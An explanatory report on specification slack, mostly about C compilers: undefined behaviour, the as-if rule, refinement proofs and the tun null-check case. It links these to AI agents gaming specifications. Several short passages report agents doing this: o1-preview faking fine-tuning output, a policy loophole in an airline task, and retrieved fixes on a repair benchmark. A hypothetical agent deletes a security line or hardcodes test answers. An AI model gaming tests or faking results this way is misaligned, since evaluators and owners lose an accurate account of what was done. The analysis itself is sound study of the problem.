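# When exploiting slack in a specification counts as legitimate optimization

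## What slack in a specification is, and why using it is disputed

A *specification* is the set of stated requirements that a result must meet, such as the published standard of a programming language, the written prompt that gives an AI system a task, or the tests that a program has to pass. None of these settles everything, and a specification's *slack* is the room it leaves for different results that all satisfy it. For example, if someone asks for a customer list sorted by surname and two customers are called Smith, either order of the two satisfies the request.

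Slack makes it possible to speed up a program without breaking it. A *compiler* translates the code a person writes into instructions that a processor can execute. Most compilers also perform *optimization*, which means changing the program so that it runs faster or takes up less space while still doing its job. Compilers have done this for decades, and more recently people have begun to give the same work to *AI coding agents*, language models that can read files, edit code, run it and try again based on the result. Either way, the owner gets back a different program and has to decide whether the difference is fair.

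For AI agents, that decision usually falls to an *evaluator*, the person or organization that sets the task and interprets the result. Evaluators rarely read every submission and instead rely on a *grader*, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. For code, the grader usually runs the program and checks whether the tests pass. A grader is therefore also a specification and has slack of its own.

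### One deleted line

Venkatesh, Handadi and Mory (2019), in *The Security Implications Of Compiler Optimizations On Cryptography*, give an example that fits in four lines. With some names changed, it runs:

```c
int key = load_key();
int result = scramble(key);
key = 0;
return result;
```

The third line writes a zero into a variable that nothing reads afterwards. The C standard requires a compiler to preserve only a program's *observable behaviour*, roughly its output, so a compiler may drop the line. In the original example, the Clang compiler dropped it at a low optimization setting.

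Suppose the owner gives the same function to an AI agent, asks for a faster version, and supplies tests that check whether the returned value is correct. The agent can delete the same line, and every test will pass.

Whether the owner should be pleased with the deletion depends on why the line was there. If an earlier version of the function used `key` again further down and a programmer forgot to remove the reset, the deletion tidies the code and makes the function slightly leaner. But if the programmer added the line to wipe a cryptographic key from memory so that an intruder could not read it later, the owner has lost a protection without any test failing, and may fairly feel cheated. The edit is the same in both cases, and no test or rule in force distinguishes them.

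### Three kinds of slack in the C standard

The committee that wrote the C standard sorted what it left open into grades. Martin Sebor of Red Hat recounts the origin in *How to categorize C programs by behavior* (2022). In the early 1980s the committee set out to write down the rules that existing compilers already followed, and found that the compilers disagreed. Some had diverged because the original manual was ambiguous, others because their makers had added features for a particular machine. The committee did not want to break those compilers or the large body of C code written for them, so it left some questions open, with different duties attached.

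*Implementation-defined* behaviour is a choice that the compiler's makers must make and document. For example, the expression `-8 >> 1` shifts the bits of a negative number one place to the right. If the compiler fills the vacated place with a copy of the sign bit, the result is −4; if it uses a zero, the result is a large positive number. GCC, a widely used free compiler, is documented as copying the sign bit. Clive Feather's *Understanding the Standard*, a guide to the 1990 edition, traces much of this freedom to differences in hardware. That edition let the compiler choose even the result of `7 / -2`, because some processors' divide instructions rounded towards zero and gave −3, while others rounded down and gave −4. Requiring either result would have meant extra code on the other machines. The 1999 edition requires −3. Sebor counts 127 implementation-defined items in the standard's own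 list, and warns that some compiler makers never document their choices.

With *unspecified* behaviour, the standard again permits two or more outcomes, but nobody has to document which one occurs, and it may change from one moment to the next. For example, if `s` points to an empty piece of text, the expression `s == ""` tests whether two empty texts are at the same place in memory. The result is true if the compiler stores one shared copy and false if it stores two. Both compilers are correct, and the program must run properly in either case. The order of the two Smiths is also unspecified, because C's standard sorting function may return elements that compare as equal in either order.

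*Undefined* behaviour is the widest grade. It covers program actions "for which this document imposes no requirements", according to the current standard, as quoted in Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft paper for the C committee's study group on the subject. For example, if `x` is an ordinary signed integer, `x + 1 > x` is true for every value except the largest that the type can hold, where the addition overflows. Signed overflow is undefined, so a compiler may replace the whole expression with "true", as cppreference's *Undefined behavior*, a programmers' reference page, demonstrates with compiled code. The standard's annex lists more than 200 undefined cases, and Sebor points out that the list is incomplete because anything the text fails to define is also undefined. By that measure, most real programs contain some undefined behaviour. This is often harmless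 because another standard or the compiler's manual supplies the missing definition.

The *Rationale* that ANSI, the American standards institute, published with the draft C standard in the late 1980s explains that leaving some behaviour open let compilers differ, compete on quality and offer popular extensions while still conforming. It adds that compiler makers needed undefined behaviour so that they would not have to catch certain errors that are hard to diagnose. The committee also had to cover machines that handled overflow differently. On many machines, an integer that grows too large wraps around to a negative number, while on others the hardware signals an error. Feather recalls a computer on which a floating-point overflow stopped the entire machine and set a light flashing until an operator pressed a button.

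The standard also leaves some behaviour undefined to avoid extra work at run time. If a program stores a value at position `x` of a five-element array, a language that defined what happens when `x` is 42 would have to test `x` before the write. Svoboda uses this case to argue against the common belief that all undefined behaviour results from oversight or failed negotiation. Even very small programs can benefit. In *The Value of Undefined Behavior*, Chris Wellons (2018) compiled a loop that compares two stretches of text, first with signed counters and then with unsigned ones, whose overflow the standard does define. The signed loop took five instructions and the unsigned loop eight. Wellons calls undefined behaviour "slack" that lets a compiler produce efficient code for its target, and adds that modern optimizers have come to use it, or abuse it, far more aggressively than its original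 purpose suggests. Programmers and compiler writers still disagree about whether such a gap amounts to permission.

ANSI's *Rationale* describes the standard as a treaty between implementor and programmer. According to the C FAQ, a long-standing collection of answers for C programmers, the compiler's makers promise certain features and the programmer promises to follow certain rules. If either side breaks its promise, nothing is guaranteed to work. When a compiler removes an overflow check, the programmer can at least find the clause in the standard that allowed it.

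Even the C standard has accidental holes. Svoboda notes that the 1999 edition neglected the remainder of the smallest integer divided by −1. Mathematically the remainder is 0, but the quotient is too large for the type, and the committee didn't explicitly declare the operation undefined until 2011. Task prompts and test suites for AI agents have many more such holes, and no published annex lists them. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a collection of technical tasks for agents, which found that a prompt could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place. An agent can fail such a task through no fault of its own. It can also pass a task without doing everything the prompt asks if the tests don't check all of it.

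### Specification gaming

AI researchers first met the problem in agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a numerical reward strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave the standard definition of the problem as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face, instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one.

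The essay compares this with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol that startled human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Nobody had intended that move either, but the rules of Go fully define winning, so a surprising way to win still counts. Krakovna and colleagues place the two cases, both products of the same ingenuity, at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". They also expect the difficulty to grow as algorithms become more capable, since a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, and the weaker one would then end up closer to the intended result.

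On their account, ingenuity produces welcome solutions when the specification is right and gaming when it is wrong, so the fault lies in the specification. This helps a designer who is about to write a specification more than it helps an evaluator judging a finished solution. The evaluator finds out that a specification was wrong by noticing that some solution satisfied it but was not what anyone wanted. To apply the definition, the evaluator must therefore already understand the intention independently of the specification.

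In a simulated airline task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. Anthropic reports that the model failed the test as written but "came up with a better solution for the user". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces more of the company's comment, which praises the result as creative problem solving but acknowledges that in other contexts a clever path around intended constraints could count as reward hacking. The loophole left the passenger better off, but a real airline would have had reason to complain. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one, the model stopped using the loophole.

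### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

"Reward hacking", the phrase in Anthropic's comment, is the most common name for exploiting slack in a specification, and people use it for two different things. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay from the AI safety community, distinguishes the two.

One kind of reward hacking is defined by how a model was trained. Developers train a model *M* with a reward function *R*, but what they want corresponds to a different function *R′*. If *M* learns behavior that scores high on *R* and low on *R′*, it has exploited a misspecified reward. Examples include the flipped Lego block and a chatbot that learns flattery because the people or models rating it preferred flattery. Nobody can establish this kind of reward hacking without knowing what reward the model was trained on.

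The other, which the essay calls task gaming, is conduct on a particular task that someone has set in words. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes (further trains) a model, without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, the agent rewrote the script to copy a reference model and add a little random noise to its numbers, so that the output would look like the result of training. A reader can judge that case from the instructions, the script and a description of the script's purpose.

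Reward hacking and task gaming often occur together, because training rewarded the cheating, but either can occur without the other. Training can reward flattery, which involves no cheating on a set task. The essay also cites experiments in which models took up task gaming after training on documents that only discussed reward hacking, or after training in which every reward went to a correct outcome. It proposes using "reward hacking" only for the training phenomenon.

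In this report, *specification gaming* means satisfying the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome, regardless of what training led to it. The definition leaves out training because someone evaluating an optimized program can inspect the task, the tests and the code, but seldom the training reward. Where "reward hacking" appears, it is a source's own phrase, usually for the same thing.

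### Why satisfying the specification decides so little

*S* is the set of programs that satisfy a specification, and *W* is the set that the requester would accept on learning how they work. Anything that optimizes for speed searches *S* for a fast program. The result is a good optimization if it is also in *W*, and specification gaming if it is not. Knowing that a program satisfies the specification therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is a legitimate speed-up or an exploit.

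Hard optimization makes the gap between *S* and *W* matter more, because skipping work is a reliable way to save time. Suppose the tests for a slow function use ten fixed inputs. A program that stores the ten answers is in *S* and will run faster than almost any program that computes them. Adding tests shrinks *S* and rules out that particular trick, but it still leaves *W* unstated, and *W* may exist only as an expectation the requester never thought to mention.

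*W* also depends on the purpose of the request. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited agents' runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in software projects. It found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful repairs, the agent had retrieved the existing fix rather than worked it out. Cursor calls this reward hacking, which is a fair label when the purpose is to test repair skill. But a maintainer who only wanted the fault fixed would have welcomed the same patch, and might have been annoyed if the agent had spent an hour working out a fix it could have looked up.

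## Observable behaviour: what a compiler has to preserve

A compiler cannot determine a program's purpose from its code. It cannot tell whether a line guards a secret or whether anyone will look at a result, yet it makes many changes to the programs it translates. Language committees therefore gave compiler writers a rule that does not depend on purpose. The rule lists the effects that a compiler must preserve and allows it to change everything else.

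### The as-if rule

C++ grew out of C and has nearly the same rule. *General principles*, a chapter of the current C++ draft standard, describes an *abstract machine*, an imaginary computer that executes programs exactly as the language prescribes. Real compilers "need not copy or emulate the structure of the abstract machine". They have to reproduce only its observable behaviour, which has three parts:

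- Reads and writes of *volatile* objects happen strictly as the program prescribes. Programmers mark a variable volatile when something outside the program, such as a hardware device, may read or change it.
- Data that the program writes to files reaches the operating system.
- On an interactive device, a prompt appears before the program waits for the answer.

The *as-if rule* lets a compiler change anything as long as the program's observable behaviour is the same as if it ran as written. Observable behaviour does not include running time, memory use, or the values a program computes on the way to its output, so a compiler that made every program ten times slower would still conform. The definition also leaves some slack, because each compiler's makers decide what counts as an interactive device.

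*The as-if rule*, another cppreference page, lists two exceptions that let a C++ compiler change observable behaviour as well in order to save work. One is *copy elision*, which lets the compiler skip copying an object. If the programmer has written code that prints "copied" whenever the object is copied, the message disappears along with the copy. The other exception lets the compiler remove some requests for memory, even if the programmer has replaced the standard allocation function with one that logs each request. The log entries for the removed requests then disappear too.

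### Removing dead code

The simplest use of the rule is *dead-code elimination*, which removes computations whose results cannot affect observable behaviour. Take this function:

```c
int invoice(int quantity, int price) {
    int total = quantity * price;
    int average = total / quantity;
    int discount = total / 10;
    printf("%d\n", total);
    return total - discount;
}
```

The compiler works backwards from the effects it must keep. The call to `printf` outputs `total`, so the multiplication has to stay. The function also returns `total - discount`, which the caller might print, so a compiler that analyses this function alone has to keep `discount` too.

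The program never reads `average`, and computing it prints nothing, writes no file and accesses no volatile object, so the compiler deletes the line. With a quantity of 4 and a price of 25, both versions print 100 and return 90. A footnote in *General principles* illustrates the as-if rule with this case. The same reasoning applies to the deleted line that wiped a cryptographic key.

The two versions of `invoice` can differ only when the quantity is 0. In that case the original divides by zero, which is undefined behaviour, while the shortened version prints 0 and returns 0. The two functions are therefore not equivalent, and a rule that required equivalence would forbid the deletion.

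### Refinement

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, calls equivalence "too strong to be usable", partly because of unused divisions like this one. The relation that compiler researchers use instead is *refinement*. Write Beh(*P*, *x*) for the set of observable behaviours that the language allows program *P* to show on input *x*. A compiled program *Q* refines *P* if, for every input *x*,

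Beh(*Q*, *x*) ⊆ Beh(*P*, *x*).

The compiled program can do only what the original was allowed to do. For a compiler, the set *S* of programs that satisfy the specification is therefore the set of refinements of the source.

Suppose function `a` prints the letter A, function `b` prints B, and a program calls `add(a(), b())`. C and C++ leave the order of argument evaluation unspecified, so the source allows two outputs, AB and BA. If a compiler always chooses left-to-right order, the compiled program can only print AB. The set {AB} is a subset of {AB, BA}, so the compiled program refines the source. A compiler that always chooses the opposite order, so that the program prints BA, is equally correct.

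Refinement lets a compiler remove choices that the source allows, but not add new ones. If the source calls `a` in one statement and `b` in the next, the only allowed output is AB, so a compiled program that sometimes printed BA would be wrong.

Undefined behaviour fits the same definition. If running *P* on *x* leads to an undefined operation, the standard places no requirements on the result, so Beh(*P*, *x*) contains every possible behaviour. Every set of behaviours is a subset of that one, so any output is a correct refinement. Lopes and Regehr illustrate this in *Alive2 Part 1* with two functions that divide `x` by `y`, the second of which returns 8888 when `y` is zero. The second refines the first, because division by zero is undefined in the first, but the first does not refine the second, because code that relied on the 8888 would lose it.

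Compiler writers sometimes mistakenly introduce an overflow that the source program didn't have. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, found that the LLVM compiler, which underlies Clang, rearranged a sum of four 8-bit numbers, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, into (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*) so that the processor could do two additions at once. The two sums are mathematically equal, but an 8-bit signed number can't exceed 127, and LLVM had marked the additions as ones that must not overflow. With the values 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original runs through 0, 100 and 0 without overflowing, while the new version adds 100 to 100 and overflows. The fix kept the rearrangement and dropped the no-overflow mark.

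C++ is still changing how much behaviour a compiler must preserve when a program performs an undefined operation. Older wording guaranteed nothing about such an execution, not even the part before the undefined operation. In *Partial program correctness*, Herring (2025) gives the example of a function that prints "Null!" when it receives an invalid null pointer and then uses the pointer anyway. Because that use is undefined, a compiler could delete both the check and the message, although Herring notes that current compilers don't. The C++26 draft adopts Herring's remedy of *observable checkpoints*. Output that a program delivers before a checkpoint must appear, whatever undefined operation follows, and the standard library's output functions set checkpoints automatically. The text is still a draft because the first international ballot failed over a different feature, as Sutter (2026) reports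 in *C++26 is done (again)!*.

Refinement is also stricter than many users need. Leroy imagines an application whose specification is "print a prime number". The source prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11. Both outputs meet the specification, but 11 was not among the source's behaviours, so the compiler has failed. Leroy grants that judging by the application's specification would allow more optimizations, but someone would have to state that specification for every application and redo the proof whenever it changed. AI agents usually work under this looser relation, since a prompt and a set of tests describe acceptable results and may barely specify how closely to follow the old program.

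### Proof for a whole compiler, or for one function

Researchers establish refinement in two ways. The first is to prove once that a compiler can never break it. CompCert, a C compiler from Leroy's group, has such a proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq. The proof establishes that if CompCert successfully compiles a source program that never performs an undefined operation, every behaviour of the machine code is a behaviour of the source program. By the time of Leroy's talk *Verifying a compiler* (2011), the work had taken 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years.

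A compiler rewrites a program in stages, and the proof handles them one at a time. Blazy (2025) counts 18 stages in CompCert. If each stage's output refines its input, the final code refines the source, because a subset of a subset is still a subset. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) describes the usual method for a single stage. The prover defines what it means for a state of the old program to match a state of the new one, then shows that whenever the old program takes a step, the new one can take steps that lead to a matching state and produce the same external events. The new program need not reproduce the contents of the old one's registers and memory, which are internal.

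The theorem does not apply to source programs with undefined behaviour. It also allows CompCert to reject a program, so a compiler that rejected everything would technically count as verified. In the version Leroy describes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, the proof did not cover the parser, assembler or linker.

The second way is *translation validation*, which checks individual results of compilation rather than the compiler itself. LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of code, and Lopes and colleagues considered a full proof impractical. Their tool Alive2 takes one function before and after an optimization and translates both versions into logical formulas. It then uses an automatic solver to search for an input on which the new function does something the old one could not have done. Alive2 prints any such input as a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the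 optimization was correct for that function, within the tool's limits.

Alive2 follows loops only for a fixed number of iterations and can't check optimizations that work across several functions. When Lopes and colleagues compiled the database program SQLite, the optimizer produced about 12,200 changed versions of functions. Alive2 confirmed 2,314 of them and flagged 38 as violations, but it timed out on 2,102, and another 7,543 used features it didn't support. In a separate trial, it caught 29 of 36 LLVM bugs that others had reported. One of the seven it missed would have required following a loop for about 65,000 iterations.

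The advantage of validation over a compiler proof is that nobody has to trust the optimizer. Leroy shows that an arbitrary compiler combined with a proven validator is as reliable as a proven compiler, since the validator rejects any output it can't verify. According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), CompCert has used proven validators for some optimizations, and another group validated the machine code that GCC produced from the 9,500 lines of C in seL4, an operating system kernel. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, in which a language model writes a proof that one LLVM function refines another and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects it. The model's mistakes can waste time, but Lean won't accept a false proof.

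### What passing tests establish

Most optimized programs are checked with tests rather than either kind of proof, whether a compiler or an AI agent did the optimizing. A test runs the program on one input and compares its behaviour with what someone expected, so a test suite checks refinement on only a finite number of inputs. It can reveal a violation of refinement but can't prove that there are none.

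Suppose an optimizer replaces `x / 4` with the shift `x >> 2`, which is often faster. Both give 1 for 7, but for −7 the division gives −1, while the shift gives −2 on a compiler that copies the sign bit. Tests that use only positive numbers will never reveal the error. Testing every input is rarely practical, because a function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs.

Tests can also be too strict. A test that requires the `add(a(), b())` program to output AB rejects a correct compiler that evaluates the arguments from right to left.

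LLVM's own tests seldom fail on the main development version, but Lopes and colleagues found and reported 47 new bugs by running Alive2 over the same test programs. Lopes and Regehr attribute the missed bugs mostly to coarse checks. For instance, a test for turning a division into a shift might check only that the compiled code contains a shift instruction. Leroy's *Compiler verification* (2014) quotes a team that spent two and a half years feeding randomly generated programs to compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tried had at some point silently produced wrong code from a valid program. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reported 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM, of which developers have confirmed 106.

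Testing has one advantage over the proofs in that it runs the finished executable, including whatever the assembler and linker did to it, so it can expose faults in parts that a proof never covered.

### A benchmark that computes nothing

A programmer wants to know how long a million additions take and writes:

```c
start = clock();
for (long i = 0; i < 1000000; i++)
    sum += i;
stop = clock();
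```

Suppose a program times a loop that does a million additions into `sum`, and nothing reads `sum` afterwards. The compiler deletes the loop as dead code, and the program reports that the additions took no time. The programmer may well feel cheated, but the compiler has preserved all the observable behaviour it is required to. Requiring it to preserve running time as well would rule out every optimization, because they all change the running time.

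If the program prints `sum` at the end, the compiler has to preserve the printed value but not necessarily the loop. The value is always 499,999,500,000, so the compiler may calculate it in advance and store the number. The example in *The as-if rule* makes both the input and the result volatile. Its program reads a number, passes it through several small functions and writes out the result. GCC had to keep the read and the write, but it reduced everything between them to 2 × input + 3, which left no function calls to time.

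So the as-if rule allows what the compiler does in all these versions, but the benchmark's author is left with a useless number. This matters to anyone who grades programs by speed, because a correct optimization can remove the work a benchmark was meant to measure.

### Programs that rely on an implementation's habits

Wellons's *The Adversarial Implementation* describes a case where the programmer is the one who used the slack. A short Python program opens a file about a million times and never closes it. The program runs without error under CPython, the most widely used implementation of the language. CPython counts the references to each object and closes a file as soon as nothing refers to it. Python's specification doesn't require this. A later implementation, PyPy, leaves such files open until it next clears out unused objects, and the same program stopped there with the error "Too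 many open files".

PyPy is correct by the language specification, which allowed files to close early or late, but not by CPython's actual behaviour. CPython always closed files early and the program depended on that, so running it on PyPy produces an error that never occurred on CPython. Refinement gives a clear answer under either standard, but someone must first decide which set of behaviours the new implementation has to stay within.

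Wellons follows the specification and calls the program incorrect. He argues that experiments can't establish what a language guarantees, since code may work only because of how one implementation happens to behave. A million successful runs on CPython would all show the same permitted behaviour. He suggests imagining a hostile but conforming implementation and asking whether it could break the code. This standard is demanding, and he concedes that an assumption with no guarantee behind it may still be reasonable in a given situation. For example, a script that will only ever run on CPython loses little by relying on CPython's behaviour.

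### The list has to come first

The formula for refinement contains a term, Beh, that people define differently. LLVM replaces some calls to `printf` with calls to the simpler function `puts`, which outputs the same text. By the C++ draft's list, the behaviour is unchanged, since the same data reaches the same place. CompCert's model records each call to an external function as an event, so under that model the two programs behave differently. Alive2 would also have reported a violation if Lopes and colleagues had not specified how the two functions relate. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice of behaviours as a parameter of its framework, and in one example defines a program's behaviour as its peak heap use. Under that definition, an optimization that lowered peak heap use would change the program's behaviour.

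Even specialists working on a single compiler may not have agreed on what it has to preserve. Lopes and colleagues found that LLVM's documentation was vague about how one common instruction treats undefined values. Different parts of the compiler used several of the at least five possible readings, and the conflict led to wrong code in real programs. A solver could not determine which part was at fault, so the researchers had to present the options to LLVM's developers, get them to choose one, and then help correct the documentation and the code. They write that they didn't insist on their own reading of LLVM's rules, but "we do insist that it [LLVM] conforms to some semantics".

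An owner who asks an AI agent to make a program faster without changing what it does usually hasn't specified whether "what it does" includes log messages, the wording of errors, or peak memory use. If the faster version drops the log messages, the owner can't use refinement to check whether the agent broke the program until someone decides whether those messages were part of its behaviour.

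## Undefined behaviour: the dispute over reading a gap as permission

Once a C program overflows a signed integer or reads through a null pointer, any output counts as a correct refinement. Compiler writers therefore write optimizations that are correct only if such runs never happen, which is what they mean when they say that a compiler "assumes" there is no undefined behaviour. Many programmers object that the standard left a gap without giving anyone permission to exploit it.

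### An overflow check

Suppose a program keeps an account balance `a` in a 32-bit signed integer, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. It should accept a deposit `b` only if the deposit is positive and the new balance still fits. A programmer writes:

```c
if (a + b > a)
    accept(b);
```

On current processors, a sum that is too large wraps around to a negative number. If the balance is already at its maximum and someone deposits 1, the sum is −2,147,483,648, which is less than `a`, so the program rejects the deposit. The check therefore usually works when the program is compiled without optimization.

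Popescu and Lopes (2025) explain in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* that an optimizing compiler may replace the condition with `b > 0`. If `a + b` doesn't overflow, it is the ordinary sum, and subtracting `a` from both sides leaves `b > 0`. If it does overflow, the standard places no requirements on the result, so the compiler may use any answer, including that of `b > 0`. With the new condition, the program avoids an addition, but it also accepts the deposit into the full account, and the balance becomes negative.

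Programmers often write expressions like this to catch overflow. A safe version is `b > 0 && a <= INT_MAX - b`, where `INT_MAX` is the largest `int` value. When `b` is positive, the subtraction can't overflow, so the compiler has to keep the test.

### The null check in Linux's tun driver

In July 2009 Brad Spengler, a developer of security software, published an attack on tun, the Linux kernel's driver for virtual network devices. Zdrnja (2009), in *A new fascinating Linux kernel vulnerability*, printed the lines at fault:

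```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The variable `tun` holds the address of a record. The first line reads a field of that record, and the second tests whether the address is null, meaning that there is no record. A careful programmer would have put the test first.

Reading through a null pointer is undefined. So either `tun` is null on the first line, in which case the compiler may do anything, or it is not null and the test on the second line can't succeed. The test is unnecessary in both cases, and GCC deleted it.

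The missing test would normally have made no difference, because the kernel forbids access to the memory at address zero, so a null `tun` stops the process on the first line, before the test. Spengler's attack first placed its own memory at address zero, which the default policies of the security module SELinux allowed any program to do, so the read succeeded. The test would then have caught the null pointer and returned an error. Without it, the kernel went on to use a record the attacker had written, and the attacker gained control of the machine.

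Zdrnja wrote that the compiler had introduced a vulnerability that didn't exist in the source code. Several readers commented that the source was faulty whatever the compiler did. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) calls the misplaced read a mild defect that the deletion turned into an exploitable one. This partly supports both sides, because the programmer's mistake alone could crash a process, but taking control of the kernel also required the optimization.

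### A search that never ends

A C or C++ program can also get into trouble just by running forever. Regehr's *Compilers and Termination Revisited* discusses a function that, shortened and with its variables renamed, looks like this:

```c
int fermat(void) {
    int x = 1, y = 1, z = 1;
    while (1) {
        if (x*x*x + y*y*y == z*z*z)
            return 1;
        /* go to the next x, y, z up to 1000, then start over */
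    }
    return 0;
}
```

The function searches for a counterexample to a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem. None exists, so it should search forever. Its numbers stay below the 32-bit limit, so nothing overflows. But when John Regehr, who co-developed the validation tool Alive2, compiled it with Intel's and Sun's compilers, the program stopped at once and reported that Fermat's Last Theorem had been disproved.

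The C++ draft of the time stated that a loop with no input or output, no volatile accesses and no communication with other threads "may be assumed by the implementation to terminate". If the loop terminates, it must leave through `return 1`, its only exit. Nothing else in the loop is observable, so the compiler can return 1 without doing the search. When Regehr changed an earlier version of the program to print the three numbers as well, the compilers had to generate code for the search, and it ran forever.

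Some programmers write infinite loops on purpose. Linux 2.6.0 handled fatal errors with a function that ended in an empty infinite loop, to keep the processor from doing anything further. If a compiler removed such a loop, the processor would execute whatever code came next in memory. Regehr reports that this happened to a group that used LLVM for embedded devices.

### The compiler writers' argument

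Compiler writers can defend all three results with the same argument:

1. The standard places no requirements on a run that performs an undefined operation.
2. A programmer who writes C undertakes to avoid such operations.
3. An optimizer that relies on this undertaking merely works out its consequences, with no ill will towards the programmer.
4. Fast code depends on those consequences.

Chris Lattner, the architect of LLVM, writes in the LLVM Project's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #3/3* (2011) that undefined behaviour is valuable to an optimizer because it means "this operation is invalid - you can assume it never happens". Lattner adds that most of the code these optimizations remove was not written by hand. Nobody writes `x * 2 / 2`, but the expression turns up when a compiler expands macros or copies small functions into the places that call them. Redundant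 null checks arise in the same way. A helper function may test its argument to protect careless callers, but the test is unnecessary once the compiler has copied the function into a caller that has already used the pointer. The optimization that made the tun driver exploitable mostly removes checks like this.

Yodaiken's *C STANDARD UNDEFINED BEHAVIOR VERSUS WITTGENSTEIN* (2018) quotes Lattner as calling undefined behaviour's place in C "a depressing and faintly terrifying thing" and seeing no solution except moving to other languages.

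### What "no requirements" allows

The 1989 C standard imposed no requirements on undefined behaviour, but it also described the permissible range, from "ignoring the situation completely with unpredictable results", through behaving in some documented way typical of the machine, to halting the compilation or the program. The 1999 edition changed "permissible" to "possible" and moved the sentence into a note. Yodaiken (2018), in *undefined behavior and the purpose of c*, objects that this turned a rule into a suggestion, because notes in ISO standards are not binding. In Yodaiken's view, compiler writers took this as permission to delete overflow tests, with the committee's tacit consent.

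The old sentence is a weaker restraint than this suggests, because its first option is broad. A compiler that turns `a + b > a` into `b > 0` has arguably ignored the overflow, and a full account that accepts another deposit is an unpredictable result. The sentence fits the tun case less well. A compiler that simply ignored the null pointer would have translated both the read and the test on the next line, and the attacker would have received only an error code. GCC instead used the read to justify removing the test, which is hard to describe as ignoring the situation.

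The C standard of the time was unclear about endless loops in a different way. It required that "at program termination" a program's files match what the abstract machine would have written. The Fermat search never terminates on the abstract machine, so on one reading the requirement never applies. On another, it applies because the compiled program did terminate, after printing a sentence that the abstract machine would never have printed. Regehr held the second view. The compiler vendors in question held the first, although LLVM's developers treated the behaviour as a bug and fixed it. As far as Regehr knew, GCC had always kept such loops.

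Read literally, the permission has no limit. In *It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior*, Regehr suggests putting the expression `-1<<1` on the first line of a program. Evaluating it is undefined in C99 and every run begins with it, so a compiler could report success and generate no code. The same reasoning would let a conforming compiler delete real programs, which would then finish almost instantly. Regehr found that most of the integer programs in SPEC's 2006 suite, which vendors use to compare machines, executed undefined operations in a normal benchmark run. Clang and GCC also executed undefined operations, even when compiling an empty file.

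Regehr was joking, and told a puzzled reader that the absurdity was the point. Still, the joke somewhat weakens the first premise, because if the standard's wording were all that mattered, an empty file would be a legitimate optimization of GCC, which nobody believes.

In practice, compiler writers don't use all the freedom the standard gives them. Lattner explains that LLVM used to delete code that wrote through a null pointer, because no valid run could reach it. Execution then fell through into whatever function came next, and people found this so hard to debug that LLVM now inserts an instruction that stops the program. Clang also adds a few instructions to make sure that a request for an impossibly large array fails, whereas GCC at the time let the size calculation overflow. According to Popescu and Lopes, Clang by default doesn't assume that a variable of an enumerated type stays within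 its declared range, because too many working programs break that rule. The standard gave the same permission in all these cases, and the developers decided how much of it to use by looking at what broke.

### A promise few programmers know they made

In a 2016 talk, which Regehr discusses in *Principles for Undefined Behavior in Programming Language Design*, the compiler developer Chandler Carruth presented the programmer's undertaking more sympathetically by comparing it to the contracts of software libraries. A library with a *wide contract* behaves predictably whatever order programmers call its functions in and whatever arguments they pass. One with a *narrow contract* attaches conditions. The encryption library OpenSSL, for instance, required a program to call an initialization function before anything else, and few people would blame the library if a program skipped that call and then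 misbehaved. By this comparison, `+` has a narrow contract, which requires that the result fit.

Contracts can be unreasonable, and Carruth proposes four requirements for a narrow one: (1) programmers must be able to check for violations at run time, at least with some probability; (2) the condition must bring significant value; (3) it must be easy to explain; and (4) existing code that works as intended must not widely violate it. Regehr thinks the list is excellent, but observes that many compiler developers will defend "to their dying breath" rules that fail it, including the one about endless loops. Programmers can't check for violations of that rule at run time, because no test lasts long enough to prove that a loop never ends.

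C does badly on the requirement about existing code. Many programmers think they are using a language that differs from the one in the standard, which Wang and colleagues call C*. In C*, integers and pointers wrap around and a null pointer is just address zero. Code is *unstable* if the C standard lets a compiler change it in a way that would be wrong under C*. Wang and colleagues built a tool, Stack, to find unstable code. It runs an optimizer twice, assuming only the second time that undefined behaviour never occurs, and reports whatever only the second run can remove.

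Wang and colleagues ran Stack on the 8,575 packages in the Debian Wheezy collection that contained C or C++ code. It found unstable code in 3,471 of them, about 40%. Null pointers were by far the most common cause, with 59,230 reports, compared with 4,364 for signed overflow. Wang and colleagues also looked more closely at systems such as the Linux kernel and the Postgres database, whose developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs that Stack had found.

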